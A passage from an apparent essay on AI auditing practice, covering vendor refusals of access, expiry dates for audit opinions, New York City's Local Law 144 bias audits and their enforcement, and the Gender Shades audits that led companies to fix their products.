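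The paper describes this as established practice and cites ISA 705 and the American standard AS 3105, but they support it only in part. Under ISA 705, an auditor whose client restricts her work asks the client to lift the restriction, tells the board if the client refuses, and looks for the evidence elsewhere. If that fails, she qualifies her opinion, issues a disclaimer stating that she has no opinion, or resigns. She may also reconsider the risk of fraud. But a disclaimer differs from an adverse inference, which is an opinion about evidence she has never seen.

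The difference matters less in finance, where banks and investors are reluctant to accept accounts with a disclaimer. An AI vendor may have no customer who insists on a clean opinion, so a disclaimer might not hurt it. This is probably the best reason to go further than financial auditors do.

How strongly a vendor's refusal of access suggests a serious fault depends on how often vendors without one refuse. Suppose 30% of vendors have a serious fault and 60% of those refuse access. If only 5% of the other vendors refuse, about 84% of refusals come from vendors with a fault. If half of the others refuse, because their lawyers refuse everyone, the figure is 34%, barely above the 30% of all vendors that have a fault.

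Vendors can have honest reasons to refuse access, such as privacy law or a contract with their own supplier. An auditor might also ask for far more than she needs and treat a refusal as evidence of guilt. *Frontier AI Auditing* allows for this by limiting the negative inference to refusals without adequate justification, and it calls for fair arbitration of disputes. The insurer has a further difficulty because it receives the bad opinion even though the vendor refused access.

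The insurer's auditor often doesn't need to guess why a vendor withholds evidence. Management agreed beforehand that the insurer must prove the assistant meets the 95% criterion, so if the vendor withholds the evidence, the criterion counts as unmet. Where no such rule exists, she can report what she asked for, the reason the vendor gave and which claims remain untested.

### Why an opinion needs an expiry date

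An opinion describes a particular version over a particular period, and vendors can change a model without changing its name. After the repair and a retest, the insurer's auditor could write:

> From 1 January to 31 March 2027, the assistant passed at least 95% of complaints to the complaints team, except for complaints in Polish. This opinion covers model version 4.1, version 15 of the vendor's instructions and the forwarding software installed on 20 December. It lapses on 30 September 2027, or earlier if the vendor changes any of these components, the insurer adds a language, or the monthly handover rate falls below 95%.

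*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends much the same for the largest developers. Each certification should state the conditions it rests on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and should lapse automatically when those conditions change significantly. Aviation already has a similar rule, under which a certified organisation must apply for an amended certificate if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

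Deciding which changes count is harder. The paper acknowledges that there is no consensus on how much a model's abilities must change before it needs another audit. If every corrected spelling mistake voided the opinion, the insurer would rarely have a valid one. The auditor and the insurer could agree on a fixed set of test cases for the insurer to run after each small change, with a full retest only if the results get worse. Gomez and colleagues expect evidence about access controls, logging and monitoring to go out of date more slowly than evidence about models but faster than evidence about governance, so the auditor could give the three parts of her report different expiry dates.

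### New York City's hiring law

A report can have all of this and still change nothing. The best place to study the problem is New York City, which passed Local Law 144 in November 2021 and began to enforce it in July 2023. The law requires employers to publish summaries of their audits, which researchers can read.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial stake in either, or have helped develop the tool. The employer must post a summary of the audit results and the date it began using the tool. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

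The audit must report the impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. An auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Penalties are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could in theory owe $546,500.

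The law doesn't set a minimum impact ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, confirms in its FAQ *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law doesn't require employers to act on a bad result, although they must still obey the laws against discrimination. The agency keeps no list of approved auditors, and its only requirement for artificial test data is an explanation of where they came from.

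Employers also decide, in practice, whether the law covers their tools. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Two companies could buy the same ranking tool, and the one whose recruiters say they weigh the score equally with work experience would not need an audit.

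The required calculation can also miss the problem. For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. For the employer with 200 female and 250 male applicants, suppose 95 women and 130 men score above the median. The rates are 47.5% and 52%, and the published impact ratio is a reassuring 0.91. But if recruiters read only the first 50 names, the relevant ratio is the 0.24 calculated earlier.

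### What employers posted

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), spent hundreds of hours looking for every published audit because the city keeps no public collection. By early November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use software to track job applicants. Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team published its data and code so that others can check the results.

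Missing audits don't prove that employers broke the law. If an employer posts nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it uses no automated tool, has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or is ignoring the law. *Null Compliance* (2024), an earlier study by Wright and colleagues, gave this problem its name. It found 13 different audit reports, in which 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8.

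The larger study was less reassuring because Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. These ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

The figures themselves were often unreliable. In 83% of audits, the employer didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and several audits had more applicants with missing information than with complete information. To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have if all the unidentified applicants belonged to it:

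selected / (applied + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

Here x is the number of unidentified applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 women and 50% of men, so the reported ratio is 1. If another 40 applicants didn't give their sex, the women's true rate could be anywhere from 50/140 (36%) to 90/140 (64%). With the men's rate unchanged, the ratio could be as low as 0.71.

On this assumption, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers say the assumption is extreme because the unidentified applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%, which still makes a reported pass doubtful in many cases. The city prohibits auditors from estimating applicants' race or sex to fill the gap.

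Auditors used test data in 16% of reports. In some, they had generated the applicants' scores at random, so the results can't be used to learn how the tool treats anyone. In others, every group had exactly the same selection rate. Several employers seem to have posted identical results for the same vendor's tool, because the law lets auditors pool data from different companies. Readers can't tell how much of that data, if any, came from the employer that posted the results.

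The researchers also couldn't find the date of first use in 86% of audits, even though the law requires it. Of 25 reports from 2023, only 13 were followed by another in 2024. The law doesn't require a version number, so when results differed between the two years, nobody could tell whether the tool had changed.

*Auditing the Audits* summarises a study by Groves and colleagues in which auditors described trouble getting the data they needed. They also worried that the law's vagueness would let dishonest companies choose flattering data.

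### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement system ineffective. The city had relied mainly on complaints and received very few. State auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consulting firm that conducts bias audits under the law and therefore has an interest in how strictly the city applies it.

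Relying on complaints is a poor way to enforce this law, even when the phone line for them works. Applicants learn about the tool from the employer's notice, so if an employer sends no notice and posts no audit, they don't know the tool was used and have no reason to complain.

The city had also reviewed 32 companies that had posted audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and where companies had posted the results. Nobody has confirmed the violations, and one company may account for several. But both reviewers had the same material, so the difference is good evidence that the city's review was too shallow. DLA Piper adds that the city's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology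 office, which had offered technical help.

All 32 companies had made some attempt to comply, so the comparison provides no evidence about employers that posted no audit. Those employers may well be the larger problem.

Mayuga (2025) had already explained part of the problem to the City Council. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, she said her department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law, and she described an "education-first approach". In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and more thorough reviews of posted audits. It would not commit to researching why complaints were so rare, setting up a process to look for violations without relying on complaints,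 or fully investigating the 17 potential violations.

The city's approach has become tougher since then. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) says that Sam Levine, former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department early in 2026 with a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. It isn't clear whether this has led to any penalty under Local Law 144. It's also unclear how much the Comptroller's audit contributed to the change, because a new mayor and a new commissioner took office within weeks of it.

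### Audits that led to repairs

Better evidence of change comes from an audit that no law required. In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini retested the products in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

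Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out and whose error rates for darker-skinned women were 31% and 23%. This suggests the audit made a difference, since a general improvement in the technology should have also helped these two companies. It isn't proof, because the audited companies weren't chosen at random. The second test used the same photographs as the first, so the audited companies may have improved more on those than on other faces.

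The first audit named the products, compared competitors on the same photographs and scored them against known correct answers. Companies and their customers could see exactly what needed to improve. The New York audits rarely allow such a comparison, because employers pool their data, use different thresholds and often don't identify the job.

The Epic sepsis model is a less certain example. Epic released its improved version the year after the University of Michigan's critical study, but may have been working on it anyway.

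Official audits can bring change too, though often slowly. The State Comptroller's 2026 follow-up found that New York City had only partly carried out his 2023 recommendations on AI governance, and a spokesperson told City & State (2026) that the city's technology office was reviewing the new report. The follow-up at least shows the public what remains undone. The insurer's auditor can do the same for the board by keeping a list of open findings, with the promised date for each, and presenting it every quarter. She closes a finding only after a retest, because a vendor's email saying the software is fixed doesn't prove that it is.

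### False comfort or weak rules?

Critics say audits like New York's are worse than useless because they reassure people without good reason. Gerchick and colleagues quote early news reports that the law would make companies prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free from the influence of "any biases", but the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit used only test data and marked every result green. One auditor gave passes even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had given a failing result. An applicant who reads such a report may drop a justified complaint, and an employer may stop looking for a real problem.

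Defenders of auditing can answer that the law was badly designed. It lets employers decide whether it covers a tool, requires nothing after a bad result and gives enforcement to an agency without the expertise. Gerchick and colleagues take roughly this view, and recommend stronger laws instead of abandoning audits. Under their proposal, employers would submit each audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish it in one place and keep the old ones. Audits would use a standard, machine-readable format, include the tool's version number and cover more groups than the law now requires.

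The defenders seem to me mostly right about New York. Better rules could fix most of the faults that researchers found, and the *Gender Shades* case suggests that a well-designed audit can lead to repairs. But no city has yet tried these stronger rules, and they would bring new difficulties.

If the law banned tools with an impact ratio below 0.8, more than half of the published audits would fail, some of them by chance. In a worked example from the city's rules, a tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. A ban would therefore need a statistical test, or a second look at small groups, before anyone had to withdraw a tool. It would also give employers a stronger reason to choose the months and thresholds that make their figures look best, so the auditor would have to choose the data.

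Even a good law can't make applicants state their race, and an audit of the tool alone doesn't cover what recruiters do with the list. Readers would still take some false comfort from a bias audit if they treated it as proof that hiring was fair.

Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires notices instead of bias audits. When someone sues an employer for discrimination, Connecticut courts may consider the employer's tests for bias. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, even if the effect is unintended.

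These laws give employers a reason to act on what they find, which Local Law 144 alone does not. They may also make employers more secretive. DLA Piper suggests that New York employers have outside lawyers review their bias audits under legal privilege, which generally keeps such advice out of court. An employer could then find and fix a fault without telling the applicants it had already rejected.
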